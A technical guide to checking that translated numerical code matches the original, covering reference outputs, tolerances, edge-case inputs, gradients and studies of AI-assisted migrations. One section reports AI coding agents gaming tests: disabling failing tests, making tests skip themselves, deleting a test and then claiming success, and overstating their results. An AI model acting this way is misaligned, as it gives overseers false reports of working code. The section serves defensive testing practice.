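A translation can pass every name check and still calculate the wrong thing. The most direct way to find such errors is to run the original and the translation on the same inputs and compare the results. Testing one function at a time makes a mismatch easier to trace, since only a few lines can have caused it. MaxText is Google's JAX code for large language models, and its developers recommend that people adding models from PyTorch compare each new layer with its PyTorch version before comparing the whole model.

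### Record what the original does

The original only has to run once on each input, because a script can save the results. This one calls `np.interp` at seven positions, with data points at (0, 0), (1, 10) and (3, 50):

```python
import numpy as np

x = np.array([-1.0, 0.0, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0])
xp = np.array([0.0, 1.0, 3.0])
fp = np.array([0.0, 10.0, 50.0])
np.savez("interp_case.npz", x=x, xp=xp, fp=fp,
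         expected=np.interp(x, xp, fp))
```

The file now holds the inputs and the seven correct results: 0, 0, 5, 10, 30, 50 and 50. They stay the same even if someone edits the original or upgrades NumPy. JSON is a convenient format for a translation into another language because Python writes enough digits to restore every 64-bit number exactly.

The script has to save the inputs as they were before the call. Suppose the original sorts an array in place with `x.sort()` and returns it. A script that saves `x` afterwards stores the sorted array as the input, and a translation that omits the sort will then pass the test. `torch.from_numpy` can cause a related problem because it makes a tensor that shares memory with the array. If one script runs both versions, a change that one makes to its input also changes the other's input. `torch.tensor(x)` avoids this by making a copy.

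Invented inputs may not resemble what the program normally handles. A small wrapper can collect real ones while the original does its usual work:

```python
import copy
import numpy as np

calls = []
original_interp = np.interp

def recorded(*args, **kwargs):
    inputs = copy.deepcopy((args, kwargs))
    result = original_interp(*args, **kwargs)
    calls.append((inputs, copy.deepcopy(result)))
    return result

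np.interp = recorded
```

After a normal run, `calls` contains every set of inputs with its result. It also shows which optional arguments the program passes, so you can check the notes in the list of counterparts against it.

To test a neural-network layer, the test also has to save the original's weights and load them into the translation. Each library fills a new layer with its own random weights, so two correct versions give different outputs until they share the same ones. MaxText's guide advises paying close attention to the weights' names and shapes when loading them. For example, the weights `W` from a NumPy program that calculates `x @ W` need their rows and columns swapped for PyTorch's linear layer.

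### Compare shape, data type and values

The test loads the saved case and runs the translated function on it. Here the function is the replacement for `np.interp` built earlier, in the file `counterparts.py`:

```python
import numpy as np
import torch
from counterparts import interp

case = np.load("interp_case.npz")
x, xp, fp, expected = (torch.from_numpy(case[name])
                       for name in ("x", "xp", "fp", "expected"))
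torch.testing.assert_close(interp(x, xp, fp), expected)
```

PyTorch's `assert_close` compares the shape, data type and values. If anything differs, it stops with an error that includes the number of wrong values and the position of the largest difference.

The pattern of the differences often reveals the mistake. If every value is off by the same factor, the cause is probably a different default, as with `torch.std`. Errors only at the beginning and end of an array suggest that the translation handles the edges differently. Correct numbers in the wrong order usually come from a swapped dimension or `repeat`.

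NumPy's `allclose` is a poor substitute because it checks only the values. According to NumPy's documentation, the two arrays need not have the same shape, since the function stretches one to fit the other where it can. For example, averaging the columns of a three-column table with `keepdims=True` gives a grid of one row and three columns, while a translation that drops this option returns a plain list of three numbers. `allclose` returns `True` for these two results, but later code that expects a grid may fail or combine the wrong numbers.

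A difference in data type can be deliberate. `np.interp` always returns 64-bit numbers, even for 32-bit inputs, while the replacement keeps the input's type. If the translator wants 32 bits, `check_dtype=False` limits the test to shape and values. But a result that changes from fractions to whole numbers is almost certainly a mistake, and it can go unnoticed when the test values are whole.

Errors can also be part of a function's behaviour. According to NumPy's documentation, `np.interp` raises a `ValueError` if the number of positions and the number of heights differ. The replacement has no such check, so with three positions and four heights it ignores the last height and returns a result. If the original program depends on that error to catch bad data, the test should confirm that the translation raises one too.

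### How close is close enough

`allclose` and `assert_close` accept a value if

|translation − original| ≤ atol + rtol × |original|

The absolute tolerance, `atol`, is a fixed amount, while the relative tolerance, `rtol`, grows with the size of the correct value. With `atol` = 0.00001 and `rtol` = 0.0000013, an original result of 30 allows a difference of 0.00001 + 0.0000013 × 30 = 0.000049. The relative part allows for the larger rounding errors in large numbers. Near zero it shrinks to almost nothing, so the absolute part keeps the test from being too strict.

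The order of the arguments matters slightly, since only the second one scales the limit. The original's result should therefore go second. NumPy's developers also warn that the default `atol` is too large for very small numbers. `np.allclose(1e-9, 2e-9)` returns `True`, although one number is twice the other. (`1e-9` is Python's notation for 0.000000001.)

The default tolerances of these functions differ widely. The last column of the table shows how long an array must be for the test to pass with `torch.std(x)` in place of `np.std(x)`, if the correct answer is 1. The relative gap between the two results is about 1/(2*n*) for *n* numbers.

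| Comparison | `atol` | `rtol` | Limit for a correct value of 1 | Array length that hides the `std` error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `np.testing.assert_allclose` | 0 | 1e-7 | 1e-7 | 5 million |
| `assert_close`, 64-bit | 1e-7 | 1e-7 | 2e-7 | 2.5 million |
| `np.allclose` | 1e-8 | 1e-5 | 1e-5 | 50,000 |
| `assert_close`, 32-bit | 1e-5 | 1.3e-6 | 1.1e-5 | 44,000 |
| MaxText, whole model | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 26 |

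MaxText's loose limit is for the raw scores of an entire language model, where the rounding errors of many layers accumulate. A test of a single function with the same limit will miss the `std` error in an array of 26 numbers.

The strictest default, in NumPy's `assert_allclose`, can instead reject a correct translation. Its absolute tolerance is zero, so if the original returns exactly 0, even a difference of 1e-17 fails. Just above 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 1.2e-7 apart, so a difference in the last digit can also fail the test. Two correct programs often differ that much because they add the same numbers in a different order. PyTorch sets its default limits by data type, so they are a sensible starting point.

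Running the first comparison in 64 bits makes it easier to tell rounding errors from translation errors. For example, a correct translation might subtract 10,000 from 10,000.001. The nearest 32-bit number to 10,000.001 is about 10,000.000977, so the result is about 0.000977 instead of 0.001. That error of more than 2% is enough to fail the test at PyTorch's default tolerances for 32-bit numbers. In 64 bits the error practically disappears.

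The saved arrays in the `np.interp` test are already 64-bit. If the translation creates its own tensors, the line `torch.set_default_dtype(torch.float64)` makes PyTorch use 64 bits for those too. When the 64-bit test passes, the translator can repeat it at the precision the program will use. A failure that appears only in 32 bits is probably due to rounding, so it is reasonable to loosen the tolerance a little. If the test fails in both, a larger tolerance would only hide the mistake.

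Many neural networks run in 16-bit formats, which keep only two or three reliable digits. PyTorch's default relative tolerance is 0.001 for float16 and 0.016 for the coarser bfloat16. *Converted, Not Equivalent* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used tolerances of 0.02 and 0.04 to compare complete training programs that AI agents had converted from PyTorch to JAX. Passing only at these limits is weak evidence that a function matches the original, so it is worth checking the function in 64 bits as well.

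The comparison also depends on how missing values are treated. A `nan` value does not equal itself, so by default `allclose` and `assert_close` report a mismatch even when both versions return `nan` in the same place. Setting `equal_nan=True` treats those values as equal, and `assert_allclose` does this by default.

### Choose inputs that can expose the error

A test with the right tolerance can still miss an error if the inputs never trigger it. Take the data points (0, 0), (1, 10) and (3, 50) again, and compare `np.interp` with a version that finds the right pair of neighbours but extends the line beyond the last data point:

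| Position | `np.interp` | Version that extends the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | 70 |

The last line segment rises by 20 per step, so the faulty version adds another 20 to the final height. The same error occurs before the first data point, where the faulty version returns −10 instead of 0 at position −1. A million tests at positions from 0 to 3 would not reveal either error.

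People do write this version. *Source code for sage.core.interpolation* (Nagarajan, 2026), part of a Python package, contains a PyTorch function described as compatible with `np.interp`. The function calculates the slope between two neighbouring points and continues the line past the ends of the data, so it returns 70 at position 4. It is correct for positions within the data, which may be all that the package needs, but someone who copies it because of its description could get wrong results.

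Measuring which lines the tests run can still miss a faulty translation. The Python tool coverage.py records these lines with `coverage run -m pytest`, and `coverage report -m` lists the lines that no test reached. This would expose an untested branch like the `smooth` option in the first section's example. But a single test at position 2 runs every line of the faulty interpolation function, so the report shows 100%.

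Random inputs help with errors that nobody thought of. If an error affects a share *p* of the possible inputs, the chance that *n* independent random tests all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an error affects 1% of inputs, the chance that 300 tests all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%. If it affects 0.1% of inputs, the chance is 74%. Reducing the chance to 5% takes about 3/*p* tests, where *p* is the fraction of inputs affected, which is about 3,000 tests for the rarer error.

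One call to a function like `np.interp` can test thousands of positions. But when an error depends on the whole array, such as the difference between the two medians for an even number of values, each array is only one test, however long it is. The random numbers should come from a fixed seed so that any failure recurs on the next run.

The formula also assumes that the random inputs can trigger the error. Random positions from 0 to 3 never leave the range of the data, and a random fraction almost never lands exactly halfway between two integers, where Fortran's `ANINT` and `np.round` differ. These inputs have to come from the translator. Most of the silent errors described so far need a particular kind of input:

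| Input to include | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| Positions before and after all data points | Interpolation that continues the line |
| A few numbers, and a single one | A different default in `std` |
| An even number of values with unequal middle ones | A median that takes the lower one |
| Six numbers to split into three pieces | A `split` that takes the length of the pieces |
| Weights that are not symmetric | A convolution that does not reverse them |
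| Halves such as 2.5 and −2.5 | A different rounding rule |
| A grid with more rows than columns | Swapped dimensions |
| Negative numbers | A different rule for remainders |

The replacement for `np.interp` passes the test with seven positions, but it fails when there is only one data point. With a single point at position 1 and height 10, NumPy returns 10 everywhere. The replacement also returns 10 at positions 0 and 2, but at position 1 it divides zero by zero and returns `nan`. This line at the start of the function fixes it:

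```python
if len(xp) == 1:
    return fp[0].expand_as(x)
```

A repeated position at the end of the data causes the same failure. NumPy does not officially support such data, but it returns the last height. The translation needs to do the same only if the recorded calls contain repeated positions.

### Functions that use random numbers

The same seed produces different random numbers in different libraries. With seed 0, NumPy's `np.random.rand()` first returns 0.5488, while PyTorch's `torch.rand(1)` returns 0.4963. A direct comparison of two programs that draw their own random numbers will therefore fail even if both are correct.

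The simplest solution is to draw the random numbers once, save them with the other inputs, and give them to both versions. The original may need a small change so that the function takes these numbers as an argument.

Dropout, a common source of randomness in neural networks, sets some values to zero at random during training. In MaxText's guide, a call to `eval()` turns it off by putting the PyTorch model into evaluation mode. Other layers also behave differently in this mode, so a second comparison should run in training mode with the dropout rate set to zero.

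When the translator needs to test the random draw itself, the two versions should agree on average. `np.random.exponential(2.0)` draws from a distribution with an average of 2. PyTorch's `torch.distributions.Exponential(2.0)` takes the inverse of the average as its parameter, so its draws average 0.5. With 10,000 draws, a correct translation's average will nearly always be between 1.94 and 2.06, so a result near 0.5 is clearly a mistake. The test should also compare the standard deviations, because a distribution with the wrong spread can have the right average.

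### Gradients

A translated function can return the right outputs and still have the wrong gradients. For example, `detach` makes PyTorch treat the second `x` in `x * x.detach()` as a constant. When `x` is 3, this expression and `x * x` both return 9, but its gradient is 3 instead of 6. A network with this mistake may still train, but badly. Song and colleagues point out that two versions of a whole program can likewise have nearly identical losses (the measure of error that training reduces) on one batch of data while their gradients differ widely.

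The original provides no gradients to record, but the translator can estimate them by moving an input slightly in each direction and seeing how much the result changes:

(f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

For the three data points above, `np.interp` returns 30.02 at position 2.001 and 29.98 at 1.999. The estimate is 0.04 / 0.002 = 20, which is the slope of that segment. PyTorch can make this comparison for the translated function automatically:

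```python
x = torch.tensor([0.5, 2.0, 4.0], dtype=torch.float64,
                 requires_grad=True)
torch.autograd.gradcheck(lambda t: interp(t, xp, fp), (x,))
```

The inputs have to be 64-bit, because the method subtracts two nearly equal numbers. They also shouldn't be at positions where the slope changes abruptly. At position 1, for example, the slope is 10 on the left and 20 on the right. The estimate is 15 and PyTorch returns 20, so the check fails even though the function is correct.

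`gradcheck` compares the translation only with itself. The version that extends the line passes because its gradient of 20 at position 4 is correct for the function it computes, even though that function differs from the original. You therefore still need to compare the translation's values with the original's. Together, the two tests also catch a translation that internally converts its tensors to NumPy arrays and calls `np.interp`, which matches the original's values but loses the gradients.

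### How much a saved reference helps an AI system

A model can also use recorded results to correct its own translation. *Agentic Framework for Deep Learning workload migration via In-Context Learning*, a June 2026 paper from a team at Google, describes a system that does this when converting PyTorch to JAX. The system first runs the PyTorch code on random inputs and saves the inputs, weights and outputs in a file to use as the test oracle. Running the code also reveals details that are hard to see by reading it, such as padding that PyTorch adds silently.

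A model then translates the code and writes tests that load this file. The tests check whether the JAX code runs and whether the shapes and values match. If a test fails, the model receives the error message and the numerical differences and tries again.

The team compared four set-ups on nine mathematical operations, such as loss functions, and 11 neural-network modules, such as attention layers. The paper gives percentages, from which one can work out the counts:

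| Set-up | Modules that ran | Modules with the right shape | Modules with the right values | Operations with the right values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2 of 11 | 2 | 1 (9%) | 4 of 9 |
| Detailed instructions | 4 | 4 | 2 (18%) | 4 |
| Instructions and repeated debugging | 8 | 6 | 3 (27%) | 8 |
| The same, with examples and saved results | 10 | 10 | 10 (91%) | 9 |

In the third row, debugging without saved results got eight modules to run, but five of them calculated the wrong values, which the team describes as a false sense of success. The model had error messages but no correct values to compare with, so it fixed little beyond what caused an error.

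It is unclear how much of the final improvement comes from the saved results, because the last set-up also added a few worked examples of correct translations. A fifth set-up with only one of these additions would have separated their effects. There were also only 11 modules, so each one changes the result by about nine percentage points. But the increase from three modules to ten is too large to be explained by one or two lucky ones.

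The team used `numpy.allclose` with what it calls a strict absolute limit of 1e-7, which seems hard to meet. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 1 are further apart than that, so every output of 1 or more would have to match exactly. Two libraries rarely agree that closely on the output of a neural network.

But `allclose` also adds a relative term, with `rtol` set to 1e-5 by default, and the paper does not mention setting it to 0. If it used the default, the limit for an output of 1 was about 1.01e-5, a hundred times looser than stated. That limit would be sensible for 32-bit numbers, so the result may well be sound. Anyone who applies the stated limit without the relative term should expect correct translations to fail.

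Experts also used the system on ten complete projects, with one or two small edits each to guide it. In four of them, including the speech recogniser Whisper and the language model T5, they rated numerical equivalence at 100%. Another four scored between 86% and 96.5%. The lowest scores were 80% for Segment Anything, which finds the outlines of objects in images, and 57% for the object detector DETR. The system had converted all of DETR's files, so a complete translation can still be far from correct. The paper does not explain how the experts arrived at these percentages, and it does not compare the system with a simpler method.

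Before choosing worked examples, the team had tried giving the model pieces of code retrieved from MaxText. Many of these dealt with spreading calculations over several chips, which was irrelevant to the task. The team reports that the retrieved code made the problem of invented API calls worse, but gives no figures. Jain and colleagues found a similar effect when a model was given the wrong page of documentation.

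### Keep the tests out of the translating model's control

A model that has to make the tests pass can do so by fixing the translation or by weakening the tests. The Google team was concerned that its agent might write trivial tests, such as ones that any output would pass. The team therefore measured the final results with separate, human-written tests that included none of the worked examples.

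An agent may misjudge its own work even when it does not cheat. Song and colleagues had agents convert training programs and kept the tests hidden from them. With one attempt per program, the best system, based on Claude Opus 4.7, converted 28.9% of the programs correctly. The interface was right in 84.4% of its attempts, but only 39.5% of those also matched the original's outputs, losses and gradients. Every system overestimated its success rate, by between 66.6 and 97.8 percentage points. The agents had run their own checks, but these covered too little.

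May, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *FreshBrew*, looked for cheating in a related task. They had seven models, all now old, upgrade 228 projects from Java 8 to newer versions. An upgrade counted as a success only if the project compiled, passed its original tests unchanged, and lost at most five percentage points of test coverage, which is the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. The coverage limit catches an agent that deletes a failing test or the code that test covers.

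For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 63.2% of the upgrades to version 17 passed the tests, but only 52.3% also kept their coverage. For o3-mini, the figures were 36.9% and 27.8%. OpenRewrite, a conventional rule-based tool, passed the tests on only 7.0% of the projects, but all of those kept their coverage.

The individual cases show what to look for. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed one project's build settings to stop two failing tests from running. GPT-4.1 rewrote a test so that it skipped itself on newer versions of Java. In a third project, the program caught and logged an error, so the test passed even though an important function no longer worked. The agent, using o3-mini, accepted this result. That looks more like carelessness than cheating, but the coverage rule also detected it.

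The five-point limit misses some cheating, because deleting one small test in a large project hardly changes total coverage. May and colleagues chose the limit after reading 50 upgrade attempts. Coverage fell by less than 2.5% in the honest attempts, and every drop above 5% came from cheating, but many cheating attempts also had drops below 5%.

Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which averages 25 scenarios with ordinary tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in the same test. These rates are not for code translation, but they show that the choice of model matters.

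Rates in everyday use may be lower. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found severe exaggeration of success in 1.8% of a public collection of real coding sessions, and in 0.1% of sessions at Transluce, the research group where Zhang works. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it could not convert, then said it had converted the project's tests.

The instructions also matter. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round. Agents also copied cheats from each other. Of those that saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% cheated anyway. So if an agent cheats on a translation, removing its attempt and starting a new session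 is safer than leaving the code in place with a comment that it is wrong.

The translator can prevent most of this by recording the original's results before the agent starts and keeping a trusted copy of the files and tests where the agent cannot change it. After the agent finishes, the translator runs the tests from that copy on the new code. If the project uses Git, `git diff` also shows whether the agent changed any tests or build settings in its own copy.

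The agent still needs some tests to find its mistakes. The translator can give it half of the recorded cases and hold back the rest, including some from each row of the edge-case table. A translation that only hard-codes the visible answers will fail the hidden cases. The prompt should also ask the agent to report any function it cannot translate, rather than hard-code its answers.

A model can help choose the inputs, since it may suggest cases the translator overlooked, and a badly chosen input wastes only a little time. The expected results should always come from running the original, because a wrong expected result could make the test accept a faulty translation.

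## Build the pieces together and run the whole program

Functions that pass their own tests can still fail when they run together. Suppose a NumPy program's `predict` function multiplies each row of data by three weights and returns a plain list of predictions. The translation uses `torch.nn.Linear(3, 1, bias=False)`, PyTorch's ready-made layer for this calculation, which returns a grid with one column. The numbers are correct, so the translator flattens the grid for the comparison and the test passes. The `loss` function, which a model translated in another session, also passes on its recorded inputs:

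```python
def loss(pred, y):
    return ((pred - y) ** 2).mean()
```

In the finished program, `loss` subtracts a plain list from a column, so PyTorch pairs every prediction with every correct answer, and three rows give nine differences instead of three. If the predictions and the correct answers are both 1, 2 and 3, the loss should be 0 but comes out as 1.33. PyTorch raises no error, and a network that trains on this loss learns to predict the same average value for every row.

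### What goes wrong where the parts meet

Mismatched data types are easier to notice. The replacement for `np.interp` needs positions and data points of the same type. One file may load the positions from NumPy as 64-bit numbers, while another creates the data points with `torch.tensor([0.0, 1.0, 3.0])`, which makes 32-bit ones. Each file works alone, but the first call that combines them stops with an error. The same happens when one tensor is on the GPU and the other is not, though only on a computer with a GPU. The translator can avoid both problems by choosing one data type and one device for the whole program at the start.

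A model may also rename the parameters of the program's own functions. If it turns `normalize(x, axis=0)` into `normalize(x, dim=0)` to match PyTorch's style, any file that still passes `axis` will fail. Pyright can catch this without running the program, but it has to check the whole folder, because each file looks fine on its own.

When a model can't see the other files, it may write a helper function that already exists elsewhere. The program then has two versions of `interp`, and fixing one leaves the other wrong. This command lists every function name that the Python files define more than once:

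```
grep -rhoE "def \w+" --include="*.py" . | sort | uniq -d
```

Some names, such as `__init__` and `forward`, normally appear many times. The others are worth a look.

Missing parts are the hardest to see because there is no faulty line to find. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), which tested AI agents on whole projects, found that they often stopped early on large ones. For example, the to-do list program Taskwarrior required at least 52 commands, and agents typically wrote 10 to 12. For the code formatter Prettier, one agent produced a program that returned its input unchanged.

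A list of every function in the original, with its new name and file, makes such gaps visible. *ReCodeAgent* (2026) describes a system that makes this list before translating anything. The system also creates the new files with empty functions for the model to fill in, so all parts of the program use the same names from the beginning.

### Start with functions that need nothing untranslated

The safest order is to begin with functions that call no other part of the program, then translate the functions that call those, and so on up to the main program. Each new function can then run as soon as it is ready. Python can work out the order from a list of which function calls which:

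```python
from graphlib import TopologicalSorter

calls = {
    "load_data": set(),
    "standardize": set(),
    "resample": {"standardize"},
    "predict": {"resample"},
    "train": {"load_data", "predict"},
}
print(list(TopologicalSorter(calls).static_order()))
# ['load_data', 'standardize', 'resample', 'predict', 'train']
```

If two functions call each other, neither can come first, and `TopologicalSorter` raises an error. *ORBIT* (2026), a system for translating C to Rust, treats such functions as a single unit.

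In *DepWareTrans*, Chand, Pretschner and colleagues (2026) measured how much grouping matters. They moved STAR, a company's time-tracking program with 1,470 files, from Java to Kotlin, a newer language that can run alongside Java. GPT-5.3 Codex first translated one file at a time while the rest stayed in Java, with up to ten attempts per file. The program compiled with only 38.16% of the translated files and passed its tests with 9.39%. In 97% of the errors, the compiler could not find a name. The researchers attribute these errors to broken links between files, so a name the compiler cannot find is not necessarily one the model invented.

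The model then translated groups of up to 25 files that depended on each other. On the first attempt, only 7.84% of the groups compiled and passed the tests, probably because one mistake is enough to fail a whole group. When the model received the error messages and could try again, every group compiled and passed. These percentages are for groups, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages for files.

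Small programs may not need grouping. When given error messages, the model translated two Java libraries of 36 and 87 files perfectly, one file at a time. In another library, grouping still failed on a single class of about 3,000 lines that much of the code relied on.

NumPy and PyTorch can also run in the same program, so a translator can replace one function at a time and keep the rest working. While the code that calls `resample` is still in NumPy, the new version can convert its inputs and its result:

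```python
def resample(t, x, y):
    t, x, y = (torch.as_tensor(a) for a in (t, x, y))
    return interp(t, x, y).numpy()
```

After each replacement, the translator runs the whole program and its tests. If something breaks, the cause is almost always the latest change. Once all the calling code uses tensors, the translator has to remove the conversions, because they would keep this step on the CPU and stop gradients from passing through it.

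### Google's system for moving models from TensorFlow to JAX

Google has thousands of machine-learning models in TensorFlow and is moving to JAX. Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write in *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* that converting the models by hand would take experts hundreds of working years. The main problems in their first attempts with an AI agent, on open-source models, were invented API calls, inconsistent style, and code that often did not build.

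The team responded with "playbooks", files of instructions added to the prompt. One explains how to work in Google's code base and another covers style. Gemini, Google's language model, wrote a third from the official documentation, listing small differences between TensorFlow and JAX. Supervised by an engineer, Gemini also drafted a fourth for YouTube's models, based on two models that people had already converted.

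Many of the differences are in default values. For example, batch normalization rescales the numbers inside a network:

(x − mean) / √(variance + ε)

The small number ε prevents division by zero. Its default is 0.001 in TensorFlow but 0.00001 in PyTorch and in Flax, the neural-network library for JAX. If the variance is 1, the two results differ by only 0.05%. If the variance is 0.001, the result with the smaller ε is 41% larger. A test with ordinary random numbers and a loose tolerance can easily miss this difference.

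The paper's example of a finished conversion sets ε correctly but gets the weight penalty wrong. To keep the weights small, the TensorFlow version adds 0.0001 times the sum of one layer's squared weights to the loss. The JAX version halves the sum and takes it over every parameter in the model. Comparing the two models' outputs would not reveal the mistake, because the penalty affects only training.

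The system divides the work among three agents. A planner breaks the conversion into steps of at most a few hundred new lines, each with a condition for success. It gets the list of dependencies from a conventional analysis tool, which is faster and more reliable than asking a model, and starts with the parts that don't depend on unconverted code. An orchestrator passes the steps to a coder, a few at a time. The coder writes, builds and tests the code, then summarizes what it changed. It gets these summaries in later steps, so it is less likely to undo earlier work or write the same function twice.

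Nikolov and colleagues tested four versions of the system on six YouTube models, with more than ten runs each. For every model, they wrote a checklist of what the converted code should contain, such as a particular loss function. Gemini then judged which items were present, without seeing the original. The table shows the average share of items it found:

| Model | Single agent | Single agent, all playbooks | Three agents | Three agents, all playbooks |
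|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 1 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Small 2 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Medium 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Medium 2 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Large 1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Large 2 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

All the converted code built, even where it contained only 9% of what it should. The basic single agent usually got the structure of the network right but left out loss functions, measurements and rules for weighting the data. Giving a single agent all the playbooks, about 3,000 lines, did not help on average. That agent often wrote a bare outline of the model and reported the job as finished. Three agents took three to five times as long but produced a far more complete result.

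The checklist is a weak test of correctness, because a model with the wrong ε could still get full marks for having batch normalization. The team had wanted to compare the numerical results of both versions, but found such tests too hard to set up for large models. The tests depended on the exact names and structure of code that did not exist yet. Transferring weights between the libraries could be as difficult as the conversion itself, and small numerical differences did not always mean a mistake.

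These problems are smaller for someone translating one program, who can choose the names in advance and has to work out the weight transfer only once. At Google, the coder still wrote its own numerical tests during the translation, and these often exposed wrong types and shapes even when the two versions never matched completely.

The team compared the time an expert needed to convert two models already in use, with and without the system. The smaller model took about 16 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI, including review and repairs, and the larger took about 32 hours by hand and 5 with AI. It is unclear from the paper whether these are the two models Gemini used to write the YouTube playbook. If they are, the savings on a new model would probably be smaller. Many of the converted models were also not yet in use, so these figures exclude the time to find any remaining subtle errors.

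### Changing every call does not make the program work

*His2Trans* (2026), a study of C-to-Rust translation, reports that 95.82% of the functions compiled at the first attempt, but the translations passed only 39.29% of the project's tests. Repairing one function at a time using the compiler's messages raised the pass rate to 94.92%.

Almeida, Xavier and Valente (2025), in *Using Copilot Agent Mode to Automate Library Migration*, found a similar gap in Python. They had GitHub's Copilot agent, running the now old GPT-4o, upgrade ten programs from version 1 to version 2 of SQLAlchemy, a library for working with databases. They listed every line that needed to change and counted how many the agent had changed correctly. In the typical program (the median), this was 100%. The programs themselves did much worse:

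| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed, median program | 100% | 39.75% |
| Tests passed, all programs together | 87.84% | 53.61% |
| Programs that compiled | 10 | 8 |
| Average number of Pyright errors | 45.8 | 35.6 |

The type checker Pyright found fewer errors after the upgrade, although many more tests failed. Anyone who had looked only at Pyright's results would have thought the programs had improved.

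Some of the failures could only appear when the parts ran together. One program stopped because two files needed each other while loading, which Python reports as a circular import. Updating the casbin library would have fixed another program, but the agent installed a different package that lacked the required class, then kept trying without progress until the researchers stopped it. In a third program, the agent had marked 18 of the 19 failing tests to be skipped if a library was missing, but they still failed after the researchers installed it.

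The instructions also made the upgrade harder than necessary by including a request for asynchronous code, which can do other work while waiting for the database. Code that calls an asynchronous function has to wait for its result explicitly, so making one function asynchronous means changing everything that calls it, including the tests. It is better to get an exact translation working before making such improvements.

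### When the build is wrong and the translation is right

A failed build does not always mean a bad translation. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* manually examined 150 failures from GPT-4o's translations. The researchers changed only how they built and tested the code. If it then passed, the translation had been correct.

Some C programs failed because the build command left out a library they needed. For example, `gcc` may need the option `-lm` to find math functions. Other programs ran out of time because the test used a limit meant for a faster language. A correct Python translation of a C++ program can easily be too slow for the C++ limit.

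Other translations failed even though the model got the calculation right. The model sometimes left formatting marks or a sentence such as "here is the solution" in the file, which caused compiler errors. Some programs defined the right functions but never called them, so they printed nothing. Correct translations also failed because of faulty tests. When a model converted one set of tests from Python to Java, about 5 to 10% of the cases contained errors. The paper does not give the share of all failures that were false, so it can't be used to correct the success rates of other studies.

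If the translated program fails, the translator should run the original program and its tests on the same computer before blaming the translation. If they fail too, the setup may be the problem. In the SQLAlchemy study, about 12% of the tests were failing before the agent changed anything.

### Compare the whole program with the original

Once the program builds, the translator can run it on the same input as the original and compare the final results. It helps to save the results of the main stages too, since a wrong number at the end could come from anywhere. If `stages.npz` holds the original's results and `stages` holds the translation's in the order they ran, this code stops at the first stage that differs:

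```python
old = np.load("stages.npz")
for name, result in stages.items():
    torch.testing.assert_close(
        result, torch.from_numpy(old[name]),
        msg=lambda m: f"{name}: {m}")
```

Programs that repeat a calculation many times need more care. If a rounding difference grows by 10% at each step, it becomes almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps, so two correct versions can produce different results. Comparing the first few steps closely and the later ones more loosely is fairer than using one tolerance for the whole run. For a neural network, the loss and gradients should match closely on the first batch, but the final weights may not.

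In *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks*, Lahlou, Hawkins and Gentine (2026) tested a scientific program this way. They used AI agents to convert 19,000 lines of Fortran to JAX. The code simulates how plants and soil exchange heat, water and carbon with the air. The agents translated the modules in order of dependency and checked them against saved Fortran results, but some routines depended so heavily on the rest of the model that nobody could test them separately.

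Joining the modules revealed mismatched array shapes and different ways of numbering array elements. After fixing these, the team simulated a walnut orchard for 31 days in half-hour steps and compared the results with the Fortran version's. The outputs matched, but the gradients worked only after another 48 bug fixes.

The most common of these bugs, with 17 cases, can also occur in PyTorch. In this line, `torch.where` uses the square root for positive numbers and 0 otherwise:

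```python
y = torch.where(x > 0, torch.sqrt(x), 0.0)
```

If `x` is 0, the result is correctly 0, but the gradient is `nan`. PyTorch also computes the gradient of the square root, which is infinite at 0, and multiplies it by zero. Replacing `torch.sqrt(x)` with `torch.sqrt(x.clamp(min=1e-30))` fixes the problem.

### Two large programs translated in 2026

In early 2026, Andreas Kling, the founder of the Ladybird web browser project, used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to translate part of the browser from C++ to Rust. The part was the parser and compiler of its JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) reports that the work took two weeks, produced about 25,000 lines of Rust, and would have taken months by hand. He chose the order in which to translate the parts and guided the agents with hundreds of small prompts.

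From the start, the two versions had to produce byte-for-byte identical output. This is possible because the compiler produces instructions for the engine to run, and no rounding is involved. Kling compared both the instructions and the description of each program's structure that the parser produces earlier. The new version caused no new failures in 52,898 tests from test262, the standard JavaScript test suite, or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests.

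Kling then browsed the web with both versions running side by side, comparing their output on every piece of JavaScript. The project kept this comparison mode as a setting anyone could switch on, and kept another that restored the old version (Ladybird, 2026). To allow exact comparison, the Rust code closely imitates the C++ code, even where a Rust programmer would write it differently. A month later, the project removed about 20,000 lines of old C++ and only then began to simplify the remaining code, as Ladybird (2026) reported in March.

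Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, was more than 20 times as large, with 535,496 lines in the language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, using an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices.

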